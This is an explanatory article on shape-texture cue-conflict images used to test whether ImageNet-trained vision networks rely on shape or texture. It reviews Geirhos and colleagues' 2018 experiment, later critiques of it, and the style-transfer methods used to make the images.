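# Shape-texture cue-conflict images as a test of what vision networks encode

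## The question the images are meant to answer

A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one kind of object with the surface texture of another. Researchers show such images to a computer-vision network and take the label it gives as a sign of whether it follows shape or texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made one from a photograph of a cat and a picture of elephant skin. People call the combined image a cat. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, followed by indri (a lemur) at 26.4% and black swan at 9.6%. All other labels combined, including those for cats, received about 0.1%. ResNet-50 labelled the original cat photograph "tabby cat", and it gave the elephant skin alone the same top three labels as the combined image, in the same order.

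The label by itself supports a narrower claim than that the network recognises animals by their skin. How much narrower depends on what "shape", "texture" and "recognises by" mean.

### Networks, layers and units

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a confidence for each label on a fixed list, with the confidences adding up to 100%. The list comes from the training data. Most networks in this field are trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose usual training set holds about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Training gradually adjusts the network's numerical weights until its labels agree with the human ones. The procedure doesn't specify which property of a picture the network should use. In ordinary photographs, a cat's shape and the texture of its fur appear together, so a network could learn either and score well.

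A vision network computes in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. A unit is one channel or neuron of a layer, and its activation is a number or a map of numbers. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, each channel applies one small template of weights at every position, which produces a map of how strongly the matching pattern is present at each place. The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can affect its activation. *Deep Neural Networks* (Kriegeskorte, 2015) explains that receptive fields are small in the early layers and grow through the layers until the highest units take input from the whole image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches, and in each layer an operation called attention lets every patch draw on every other, so distant parts of the image can combine from the first layer.

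### What counts as shape and what counts as texture

Geirhos and colleagues use "texture" to mean an image region whose statistics are roughly the same throughout. Two patches of a picture of fur will differ in their individual hairs but have similar colours and a similar mix of hair directions. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) measured texture by running an image through a network, multiplying the activations of each pair of channels at each position, and summing the products over all positions. The sums record which features occur together but not where they occur.

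The word "shape" has several senses. A silhouette is the outline of an object against its background. Global shape is the overall arrangement of an object's contours and parts, such as the proportion of a giraffe's neck to its body. Local shape means short contours and small parts that a viewer can recognise without seeing the whole object, such as the claw of a hammer or the handle of a mug.

These borders are hard to apply to objects such as bottles. A single bottle has a shape, but a picture filled with bottles side by side has much the same statistics everywhere, so it is a texture by the definition above. Geirhos and colleagues used such pictures as texture sources, particularly for man-made objects, which often have no equivalent of fur or hide. But every bottle in the picture keeps its neck and shoulders. If a network answers "bottle" to an image with the outline of a car and the texture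 of many bottles, the scorer counts a texture answer, although the network may have responded to the contour of a single neck, which is local shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the original images in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, arguing that the supposed texture also carried colour, contours and pieces of silhouette.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses repetition to distinguish texture from shape. It defines texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, as honeycomb does, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat, whether global or local. For example, an iPod and a comic book share a rectangular outline but differ in local structure. Under this definition, the row of bottles is a doubtful texture, because a crop small enough to hold one bottle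 contains no repetition.

Papers that agree on how to classify fur can still define "shape" differently. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) include every contour that describes an object's three-dimensional form, including inner contours. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) include only the two-dimensional silhouette, regardless of the object's class. The line where an elephant's foreleg crosses its belly counts as shape under the first definition but not the second, so the two papers' measurements of shape are not directly comparable.

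### Two beliefs about what networks learn

When the image of a cat with elephant skin appeared, the more common view was that convolutional networks recognise objects by building up their shapes. On this view, early layers respond to edges, later ones to parts such as wheels and windows, and the last ones to the whole car. Kriegeskorte, for example, wrote in a review that the network acquires "complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category". But he used "shape" broadly, to mean features of any complexity that are defined by brightness or colour, which could include quite small ones.

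Part of the support came from visualisations of the image fragments that drive a given unit. In the higher layers, these often showed recognisable object parts. Kriegeskorte himself warned that the units shown were selected because they were easy to interpret, and that they might be exceptions.

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) ran a more direct test in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*. They gave three networks drawings of 61 everyday objects in colour, in grey and as black silhouettes. Accuracy was 80–90% for the coloured drawings, fell by about 15% for the grey ones and by a further 30% for the silhouettes. Although the networks had trained on photographs, their accuracy on silhouettes was still far above chance, and people also did worst on the silhouettes. In a second experiment, they used nine invented figures that varied independently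 in overall proportions (tall, square, wide) and in the character of their contours (spiky, smooth, cube-like). People judged similarity by the contours, and the networks' upper layers grouped the figures in the same way. This is good evidence for shape, but spikiness depends largely on short stretches of contour, so the networks could have grouped the figures this way without representing each figure as a whole.

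The rival belief was that local texture is enough to recognize objects. Gatys and colleagues had supplied one reason for it in 2015, when they trained a linear classifier only on their texture sums, which discard the positions of the features. The correct ImageNet label was among the classifier's five best guesses for 87.7% of images (the "top-5" accuracy), compared with 88.6% for the full network from which the sums came.

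*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) added two more. Brendel and Bethge also co-wrote the 2018 cue-conflict paper, which drew on this work. First, they scrambled images with a texture-synthesis algorithm that keeps the local features and destroys the global layout. The accuracy of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, fell from 90.1% on the clean images to 79.4% on the scrambled ones, many of which people find very hard to recognise. The scrambling algorithm relies on the internal features of VGG networks and does not work for ResNets, so this result is only weak evidence about ResNet-50.

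Their second contribution was a network that cannot use global shape at all. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which small one-pixel filters replace most of the three-by-three filters, so that even the top convolutional layer has a receptive field of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side. The procedure is short:

1. For each small patch, the network computes 2,048 features.
2. A linear classifier turns those features into a score for every class.
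3. The network averages the patch scores over the whole image, and the class with the highest average becomes the label.

Step 3 does not depend on where a patch lies. The scores are also additive, so if covering one wheel of a bicycle lowers the "bicycle" score by 2 and covering the other, far enough away, lowers it by 3, covering both lowers it by exactly 5. Brendel and Bethge point out the odd consequence that five unconnected wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of one.

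BagNets nonetheless reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet with 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of a standard 224-pixel image. With 17-pixel patches they reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in computer vision in 2012. Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0% for 9-pixel patches and 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

So ImageNet images can largely be classified without global shape. The evidence was mixed on whether ordinary networks do without it. Brendel and Bethge covered widely spaced patches in photographs, separately and together, and checked how closely the combined effect matched the sum of the separate effects. In VGG-16 they found few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, much as in a BagNet, but the interactions grew in deeper and more accurate networks.

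A local feature is also not necessarily a texture, a distinction often missing from the argument. The patches that most influenced a BagNet's classifications were often small parts of things. It identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. It identified flamingos by their beaks, which are not textures under any of the definitions above.

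Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested this middle ground. They took six silhouettes that VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, already classified correctly, and altered them in two ways. Rearranging the parts destroyed the global shape but kept most of the local contours, and the network still ranked the right label in its top five for five of the six. Giving the outline a saw-tooth edge disrupted the local contours but kept the global shape, and the network failed on all six. People given one second to look named 23% of the rearranged figures and 92% of the saw-toothed ones. Six images is a very small sample, but silhouettes have almost no surface texture, so the network was clearly using something else in them. That was most likely local shape, which a test that only pits shape against texture leaves out.

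### Four questions behind one label

The label "Indian elephant" can seem to settle several things at once, and much of the later disagreement comes from treating them as one.

Cue preference is which cue, shape or texture, decides the network's answer when the two disagree. A cue-conflict image tests this directly. Cue reliance is how much weakening a cue lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Preference and reliance can differ because, as Burgert and colleagues argue, a cue may decide the answer in a conflict by being more conspicuous, even if it isn't the more useful one in normal photographs. A network encodes a cue if its internal activations contain information about that cue, whether or not the output uses the information. Selectivity is the degree to which a single unit's activation changes with one property of the image and not with others.

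Measuring preference and measuring reliance give different results for ResNet-50. The network favors texture in the elephant-skinned cat and in most of the other 2018 images. To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs from 16 categories. Smoothing away fine surface detail while sparing strong edges left the network with 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting the image into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces, which disturbs global shape, left 83%. A six-by-six shuffle, which also breaks up local shape, left 28%. By this measure, the network depends far more on local shape than on texture.

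Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) question that conclusion in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, arguing that a fine shuffle may remove more of what distinguishes the categories than a smoothing filter does. When they compared blurring with warping at similar estimated damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blur, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture. Either way, a network's preference for a cue is different from its reliance on that cue, and reliance is harder to measure than it seems.

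A third way to answer the question is to measure what the network encodes. Islam and colleagues ran ResNet-50 on pairs of images that shared either shape or texture, but not both, and measured how strongly each unit's activations correlated across the pairs. From these correlations they estimated that 349 of the 2,048 dimensions in the last stage encode shape and 692 encode texture. The network therefore contains shape information even when texture determines the label. A test of the output can miss information that is present inside the network but overshadowed by something else, which Baker and colleagues call the "latency problem".

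None of these figures describes a particular unit. Islam and colleagues computed the 349 as a share, using correlations summed over the whole layer, and did not identify 349 individual shape detectors. A unit that is strongly active for the cat with elephant skin might be responding to the cat's outline, a pointed ear, wrinkles or just the grey colour. To separate these possibilities, one has to change the shape while keeping the texture, and then change the texture while keeping the shape. Even then, calling the unit an "ear detector" may be an overstatement because, as Kriegeskorte notes, the meaningful quantity may be a combination of many weakly active units. The network's final label doesn't reveal what a single unit responds to either. ResNet-50 computes each class score as a weighted sum over all 2,048 units of its last stage, so a unit that responds only to cats' ears could be fully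 active while the network labels the image "elephant".

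## The first experiment: ImageNet networks choose texture, people choose shape

To test whether the result for the elephant-skinned cat held more generally, Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 cue-conflict images and showed them to ten people and four networks trained on ImageNet. When people named one of the two classes in an image, they almost always chose the shape's class, while all four networks chose the texture's class more often than the shape's. Geirhos and colleagues posted the results in 2018 and presented them at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2019.

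*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) describes how children from about the age of two extend a new word for a solid object to other objects of the same shape, rather than the same size, colour or texture. Psychologists called this tendency the shape bias before the experiment, and researchers now use the same term for networks.

### Sixteen classes and 1,280 images

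Geirhos and colleagues used 16 everyday classes: five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). The classes came from an earlier study, also led by Geirhos, of how people and networks cope with distorted pictures. Kim and colleagues object that a list made for that purpose is poorly suited to comparing shape with texture. Many of the classes have large, rigid forms and clear silhouettes, which survive distortion well, but the metal surface of a car or a boat does little to identify it. The choice of classes alone therefore probably gave human viewers a reason to look at shape.

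For each class, Geirhos and colleagues collected ten colour photographs of single objects on white backgrounds (160 in all) and three texture images (48 in all). They replaced any image that at least one of the four networks misclassified, reasoning that there was no point in transferring an elephant texture that the networks couldn't recognise as elephant.

This check guaranteed that the four networks could label each texture image from texture alone, but not that they could label each object image from shape alone. A close-up of elephant skin contains no outline of an elephant, so a network that labels it correctly can do so without the shape. A photograph of a whole elephant contains both cues, and a network could label it correctly from the skin while ignoring the outline. The check may also have favoured textures that are typical of a class for networks rather than for people.

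The researchers made five images for each of the 256 combinations of a shape class and a texture class, choosing the photographs at random within each class. Pairing every object photograph with every texture would have produced 7,680 images, too many for one sitting. On average, each object photograph appears in eight images and each texture in about 27, so one unusual texture can influence many answers.

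Sixteen of the 256 combinations pair a class with itself, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture. The answer "bicycle" would fit both cues, so the researchers excluded these 80 images from the analysis. In the 1,200 images used for scoring, every class is the right shape 75 times and the right texture 75 times, so a network that answered "dog" to everything would get a shape-bias score of exactly 50%.

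### The same task for people and networks

Each trial with a human observer lasted 2.2 seconds. A small square appeared for 300 milliseconds to fix the person's gaze, then the image for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of visual noise for another 200. The person had the remaining 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons, one for each class, in a four-by-four grid. The noise served to limit feedback from later to earlier stages of human visual processing. This makes the comparison with the four networks fairer, because they process an image in a single forward pass.

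The experimenters told people to click the category they saw, or guess if unsure, and said there was no right or wrong answer. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. Before the test, each person named all 16 categories and practised on 320 ordinary photographs, with a beep after each mistake.

The study had nine experiments with 97 people and 48,560 trials, and nobody took part in more than one experiment. The main human result comes from ten of these people, aged 20 to 29, who saw the cue-conflict images with the neutral instructions, for a total of 12,800 trials.

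Each network gave 1,000 confidences, one per ImageNet label, which the researchers had to reduce to one of 16 answers. They used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to assign the labels to the 16 classes, so that "tabby cat" counts as "cat". They ignored labels outside those classes, such as "indri", ResNet-50's second choice for the elephant-skinned cat.

Published descriptions differ on how to combine a network's confidences in the labels within a class. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* describes averaging them. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the test and added them. The rule can change an answer, because ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog but only two kinds of elephant. Suppose that a network gives 50% to one breed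 of dog and 2% to the Indian elephant. Adding the confidences makes "dog" win easily. Averaging them over a hundred breeds of dog and two kinds of elephant gives "dog" 0.5% and "elephant" 1%, so "elephant" wins. The overall score seems to depend little on which rule is used. Hermann and colleagues used the sum with a publicly available ResNet-50 and obtained the same shape-bias score as Geirhos and colleagues, to a tenth of a percentage point.

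### Shape or texture without a conflict

Five of the nine experiments used images with no conflict: the object photographs, the same photographs in grey, black silhouettes, line drawings made by edge-detection software, and the texture images. People and networks recognised almost all of the object photographs and textures. This was expected for the networks, because the researchers had selected images that the networks could recognise. Removing the colour made little difference to either group. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider still on line drawings.

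These results fit the idea that networks need texture, but the networks may also fail because the pictures are unfamiliar, a problem called domain shift. Silhouettes and line drawings lack colour and shading as well as texture, and they consist mostly of flat black or white areas. A network trained on photographs has never seen such pictures. Kubilius and colleagues had used the same kind of result to support the opposite view, counting above-chance accuracy on silhouettes as evidence that networks use shape.

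Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged the problem and said it was why they used cue-conflict images. These images keep more of the statistics of natural photographs and contain evidence for both classes, so a network's answer should show which evidence has more influence. But they are still unusual pictures, so they reduce the domain shift without removing it.

### The scores

The shape-bias score is the percentage of shape answers among all answers that match either the image's shape or its texture. People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet (another early convolutional network) 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

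Beyond these four networks, Geirhos and colleagues found similar preferences in a much deeper one (ResNet-152), a wide one (DenseNet-121) and a very compact one (SqueezeNet). A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, also favoured texture, so the effect does not require training on ImageNet. However, the researchers later changed this preference by training on Stylized-ImageNet, in which each photograph has the texture of a random painting.

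The ranking of the networks is less certain than the gap between them and people. The original AlexNet and VGG-16 came from a software library called Caffe. Hermann and colleagues report that Geirhos and his co-authors later tested versions from another library, PyTorch, and that AlexNet scored 25.3% and VGG-16 9.2%. The Caffe AlexNet had looked the most human-like of the four networks, but the PyTorch version scored 17.6 percentage points lower, close to ResNet-50. A score for one trained network may therefore not hold for others of the same design.

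Two control experiments tested whether the human result depended on the neutral instructions. Ten new people saw the same images but were told to ignore the texture and name the shape. Their answers and median response time (827 milliseconds, against 828) were almost the same as the first group's. Another ten were told to ignore the shape and name the texture. They took longer, with a median of 942 milliseconds, and still gave mostly shape answers.

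Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people use shape by default and find it extremely difficult to ignore. Hermann and colleagues analysed the same data and found that people told to name the textures got only 14.2% right, when guessing would give 6.25%. Yet people had recognised almost all of the texture images when they saw them alone. Either the shape interfered with their answers or the textures had become hard to recognise in the combined images. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to label both cues in each image, so that nobody had to suppress the shape, and they named 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. Interference therefore can't easily explain everything. The 95.9% overstates how strongly people prefer shape when they can recognise both cues, because in many of the images they could probably recognise only one.

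Geirhos and colleagues also made cue-conflict images without style transfer, by cutting the silhouette of one object out of a texture image of another. The texture filled only the object and left the background white, whereas style transfer spreads it over the whole picture. Thirty-two people again favoured shape. The networks preferred texture less strongly than before, which suggests that the size of the effect depends partly on how the cues are combined. The researchers considered these images harder to interpret because they separate shape and texture less clearly.

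### Answers that matched neither class

A network shown a cat with elephant skin can also answer "chair", which matches neither the shape nor the texture. Such answers were common, but the shape-bias score excludes them. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. Hermann and colleagues trained their own copies of three of the networks and reported shape and texture answers as shares of all the images, so readers can work out the share of other answers by subtraction.

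| Network | Shape class | Texture class | Neither | Shape-bias score | Score in the 2018 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 16.4% | 41.8% | 41.8% | 28.2% | 42.9% |
| VGG-16 | 7.6% | 60.1% | 32.3% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% | 22.1% |

ResNet-50 chose the texture class for 48.4% of the images and the shape class for 11.7%, a clear preference for texture. It chose neither class for the remaining two-fifths, so "the network classifies by texture" is a poor description of what it does with those images. The shape-bias score of 19.5% excludes them. It means that when the network chose one of the two classes, it chose texture about four times out of five.

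The scores also vary between classes, for both people and networks. Geirhos and colleagues plotted them by shape, so an image with a cat's outline counts under "cat" whatever its texture. Each class has 75 images, and a network like the ResNet-50 in the table names either the shape or the texture for about 45 of them. With so few answers, chance could move a class score of around 20% by about 12 percentage points in either direction. The true uncertainty is larger, since the 75 images come from only ten object photographs.

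Larger differences between classes also don't necessarily reflect different preferences. Kim and colleagues found that both people and networks recognised a few of the texture classes well and consistently struggled with others. In one of their examples, elephant skin makes a keyboard's shape unrecognisable. Such an image lowers the shape score for keyboards, even though viewers have no real choice between the two cues.

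### Did the icons steer people towards shape?

The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that were simple pictures of whole objects. Burgert and colleagues argue that this may have biased them toward shape. Someone unsure how to classify a cat with elephant skin could choose the icon whose outline best matched what they had just seen, which would be the cat, but they couldn't do this with a grid of words.

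The objection that the icons drew people towards shape is plausible, because the images were on screen for only a fifth of a second and many were hard to recognise. But people had named the categories and practised on hundreds of photographs, so they probably knew the icons as symbols for classes and did not need to compare outlines. Someone who had noticed elephant skin could also click the elephant icon as easily as someone who had noticed an elephant's shape. The control experiments do not help decide this, since all the groups used the same icons. If the icons drew people towards shape, they would have done so even when the instructions asked for texture.

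*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) repeated the test with 240 of the original images, 52 children and adolescents, and three adults. Participants had no time limit and answered by pointing at a printed sheet. They also relied mainly on shape, so the 1.5-second deadline probably did not produce the original result. But the sheet showed the same kind of icons, so the study does not answer the objection to them.

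Burgert and colleagues tested twenty people on photographs with one cue weakened. Participants chose from an alphabetical grid of class names, with an extra button for unclear images. They kept 98% of their accuracy without the fine surface detail, 97% after the three-by-three shuffle and 76% after the six-by-six one. People who answer with words can evidently recognize objects without fine texture. But each picture contained only one class, so the experiment could not show which cue people choose when shape and texture indicate different classes.

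Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*. They covered computer models of objects from ten classes with textures from other classes, such as an elephant with the texture of a butterfly. The 125 participants answered by pressing a key assigned to each class, so they had no pictures to match the images against. They had to name the shape in one block of trials and the texture in another. People were much better at naming the shape than any of the networks were, and their lead was larger when the images were flat silhouettes filled with texture, without shading.

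People's lead over networks in recognising shape therefore appears even without icons. However, Cutler and colleagues told people which cue to name, whereas Geirhos and colleagues let them choose, so the later result does not show which cue people prefer. The two groups also used different images. To measure the effect of the icons, a study would need to show people the original images with neutral instructions and a grid of words, and none of these studies did. The icons could not have affected the networks' scores, because the networks never saw them. It remains uncertain how much of the gap between people and networks comes from the way people had to respond.

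## Making the images

Geirhos and colleagues made their 1,280 cue-conflict images with style transfer, an algorithm that keeps the layout of one image and gives it the surface statistics of another. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge invented it to repaint photographs in the style of famous artworks. Their *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) shows a photograph of the Tübingen riverfront repainted to resemble a Turner, a van Gogh and a Munch. Their earlier paper, *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015), suggested using such pictures in experiments on perception, because an experimenter could vary content and appearance independently. In practice the two do not separate cleanly, and the details of the method affect how a network classifies the images.

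### Style transfer by optimisation

The algorithm uses VGG-19, a convolutional network already trained to recognise objects, and leaves its weights alone. What changes is the pixels of a new image. For the cat with elephant skin, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The program passes the cat photograph through VGG-19 and stores the activations of one fairly high layer, conv4_2 (the second layer of the network's fourth block).
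2. It passes the elephant skin, resized to match, through the same network and stores a summary of the activations in five layers, conv1_1 to conv5_1 (the first layer of each block).
3. It creates a third image of random noise, passes that through too, and measures how far its activations are from the stored ones.
4. It works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each pixel would alter this mismatch.
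5. An optimisation routine called L-BFGS adjusts all the pixels to reduce the mismatch, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until the image settles.

The mismatch has two parts. The content loss compares the new image with the cat photograph, channel by channel and position by position. If F stands for the new image's activations at conv4_2 and P for the photograph's, then

content loss = ½ Σ (F − P)²

An ear has to produce the right activations in the right place, and the choice of layer determines how strict this requirement is. When Gatys and colleagues matched the lower layer conv2_2, the photograph kept its fine detail and the painting's texture looked blended over the top. Matching conv4_2 instead allowed the edges and colours themselves to change to suit the painting.

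The style loss compares the new image with the elephant skin and ignores position. It uses the Gram matrix, the table of summed products that Gatys and colleagues had introduced for measuring texture. Writing Fᵢₖ for the activation of channel i at position k, the entry for channels i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

The style loss of a layer is the sum of squared differences between the two images' Gram entries, divided by 4N²M², where N is the number of channels and M the number of positions. The program averages this loss over the five layers, then minimises α × content loss + β × style loss. The ratio α/β sets the balance between cat and elephant.

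### What the Gram matrix discards

A layer with two channels and three positions is enough to show the effect. Suppose that the first channel has the values (1, 0, 2) and the second (0, 3, 1). The Gram entries are:

- first channel with itself: 1×1 + 0×0 + 2×2 = 5
- first channel with second: 1×0 + 0×3 + 2×1 = 2
- second channel with itself: 0×0 + 3×3 + 1×1 = 10

Moving the third position to the front in both channels gives (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 3), and the entries are still 5, 2 and 10. Reordering both channels in the same way never changes the entries, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the matrix discards location. Reordering only the second channel, to (3, 0, 1), while the first stays at (1, 0, 2), raises the middle entry from 2 to 5.

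However, each position in a high layer depends on a large piece of the image. A position in conv1_1 depends on a patch 3 pixels wide. In conv5_1, given the layer's place in VGG-19, the patch is 156 pixels wide, about 70% of the width of the 224-pixel images that Geirhos and colleagues used. The style loss discards the location of such patches, but what lies inside them, such as a bottle's neck and shoulders, can still affect the activations. Gatys and colleagues observed that the structures carried over from the style image grow larger and more complex as the loss includes higher layers, and that nobody could render a picture in the style of *The Starry Night* without shapes resembling the stars.

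For a layer with N channels, the Gram matrix has N(N+1)/2 distinct entries. The five layers together have about 306,000, roughly twice the 151,000 pixel values in a 224-pixel colour image. Although the matrices do not record global layout, they can hold a lot of information about local shape, which explains how contours could enter the supposed textures of the 2018 images.

### A faster method for whole training sets

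Optimisation is slow because every image needs hundreds of passes through the network. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, replaced it with a single pass. The early part of VGG-19 encodes both source images, a simple formula adjusts the content image's activations, and a second network, the decoder, turns the result back into a picture. The formula, adaptive instance normalisation or AdaIN, is

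AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) × (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Here x and y are one channel's activations for the content and style images, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions. If x is (1, 0, 2) and y is (0, 6, 3), their means are 1 and 3, and y's standard deviation is three times x's, so the output is (3, 0, 6). The output has the mean and standard deviation of y, but its largest value is still in the third position, as in x.

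AdaIN transfers each channel's mean and standard deviation, which determine only part of the Gram matrix. They determine a channel's entry with itself. For example, a channel with values (1, 0, 2) has mean 1 and variance 2/3, so that entry is 3 × (1² + 2/3) = 5. They don't determine the entries that pair two different channels. Huang and Belongie nevertheless report that training the decoder with a Gram-matrix loss gave similar results. They chose means and standard deviations because they considered them conceptually cleaner.

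"Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization" reports that, for 256-pixel images, optimisation took 14.17 seconds per image and AdaIN took 0.018 seconds, or 0.027 including the encoding of a new style image. The difference hardly matters for a test set of 1,280 images, which would take about five hours by optimisation. But the 1.2 million training photographs of ImageNet would take about 197 days by optimisation on one graphics card, compared with nine hours by AdaIN.

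Geirhos and colleagues therefore used optimisation for the test images and AdaIN for the Stylized-ImageNet training set. They also wanted to keep a network from doing well on the test merely because it had trained on images made by the same algorithm. This precaution is only partial, since both algorithms use features from VGG-19.

AdaIN also lets the user set the strength of stylisation after training. Before decoding, the program mixes the content image's original activations with the adjusted ones, in proportions set by a number between 0 (no stylisation) and 1 (full stylisation). Stylized-ImageNet used 1. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used three strengths on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, to see how quickly accuracy fell as the original texture disappeared.

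### Sources, strength, colour and exemplars

The first step is choosing the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues searched the web for the name of each object plus "white background" or "texture", and sometimes took an ImageNet photograph and whitened its background by hand. Style transfer preserves the content image's whole layout, so a cluttered background would have left its own contours in the result. The scale of the texture photograph also matters. Each position in a given layer covers a fixed number of pixels, so a close-up of elephant skin and a more distant view can give different Gram matrices. With only three texture photographs per class, these differences don't average out. Partly for this reason, Kim and colleagues collected 300 photographs per class for their own test set. Running style transfer again from new noise doesn't solve the problem, because it only rearranges features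 from the same texture photograph.

The ratio α/β sets the strength of the style transfer. In Gatys and colleagues' examples, a ratio of 10⁻⁴ left hardly anything of the photograph, while 10⁻¹ left the photograph clear and little of the painting. Their finished artworks used values between 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻³. The ratio gives some control over how much shape and texture each contribute, so Kim and colleagues overstate their objection that style transfer offers no explicit control. But a fixed ratio does not make the two cues equally easy to recognise in every pair. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a bear disappears under a texture of clocks. A maker could tune the ratio for each pair, but would then need an observer to judge when the cues were equal. If that observer were a network, its preference for one cue would bias the images meant to measure that preference.

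Style transfer usually copies colour along with texture, as it does with the grey of the elephant skin. Huang and Belongie describe a way to prevent this by first shifting the style image's colours to match those of the content image. The cat then keeps its own colours, so colour is still a cue, but for the shape class instead of the texture class. Converting the finished image to greyscale removes hue but leaves differences in brightness, which also help to distinguish an elephant from a polar bear.

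### Texture over the whole frame or only on the object

Style transfer also covers the background, so the elephant skin fills the whole image, while the cat's outline takes up only a thin band of pixels. Burgert and colleagues list this as one of the original test's flaws, and two groups had already measured its effect in 2022.

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, suspected that networks prefer whichever cue covers more pixels. They trained small networks on synthetic pictures, each combining two of ten features: three shapes, three textures and four colours. They then tested the networks on all 45 possible pairs, most of which put features from different classes into conflict. The networks favoured larger features, and the preferences reversed when the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features.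 After accounting for size, they found no general preference for shape, texture or colour. A plus sign and a banded pattern are much simpler than a cat and its fur, so the study shows only that size can determine which feature a network prefers.

They then altered the 2018 images and showed them to a standard ResNet-50 without retraining it. The last two columns of the table give shape and texture answers as shares of all the images, calculated from the published scores.

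| Change to the images | Shape-bias score | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 14.1% | 51.7% |
| Cut-off objects removed from the set | 23.2% | 15.2% | 50.5% |
| Landscape as background | 55.2% | 32.5% | 26.3% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44.0% | 22.3% |
| White background, cut-off objects removed | 72.8% | 48.4% | 18.1% |
| White background, object at half size | 87.7% | 50.1% | 7.0% |
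| White background, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 38.0% | 4.7% |

Making the background white was enough to turn a clear preference for texture into a preference for shape. When Wolff and Wolff gradually restored the original background, the texture preference rose almost linearly.

A white background removes the surrounding texture, but it also gives the object a crisp outline that few photographs have. The landscape condition helps to separate these effects because it removes the surrounding texture without putting plain white around the object. The score rose by 34 percentage points with landscapes and 45 with white, so most of the effect seems to come from the missing texture, although landscapes also add their own objects and textures.

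In the rows for smaller objects, much of the apparent gain in shape preference is a loss of texture recognition. Between full and half size, shape answers rose by 6 points, while texture answers fell by 15. At quarter size the network gave fewer shape answers than at full size, yet the score was highest. Wolff and Wolff argue that shrinking an object favours shape because its area falls with the square of its width, while the length of its contours falls only in proportion to the width. But shrinking also makes wrinkles and fur finer, perhaps too fine to recognise.

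In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake faded the background of the same images in six equal steps, from full texture to plain white. Each trial used three images: an anchor, one with the anchor's shape and another texture, and one with the anchor's texture and another shape. They compared activations in the network's second-to-last layer instead of asking for labels, and counted a shape choice if the anchor was closer to the image that shared its shape. With the full background, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose shape in only about 2% of trials. With a white background, it chose shape slightly more often than texture. Two vision transformers and a network trained on video from a child's head-mounted camera chose shape in 70–80% of trials.

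Part of this increase could be an artefact. The images that shared a shape came from the same photograph and had the object in the same place, so their outlines coincided pixel for pixel. Even a ResNet-50 with random weights chose shape fairly often. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore varied the objects' size and moved them to random places, and every network still chose shape more often than chance.

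Another new set fills 16 simple, unfamiliar shapes with random patches of 16 photographed textures. Images with the same texture no longer matched pixel for pixel, and the untrained ResNet-50 fell to about chance when the objects were placed at random, as an untrained network should. The trained networks chose shape less often than they did with familiar objects, and some preferred texture when the shapes were large. Removing the background texture therefore consistently weakens the preference for texture but does not always reverse it.

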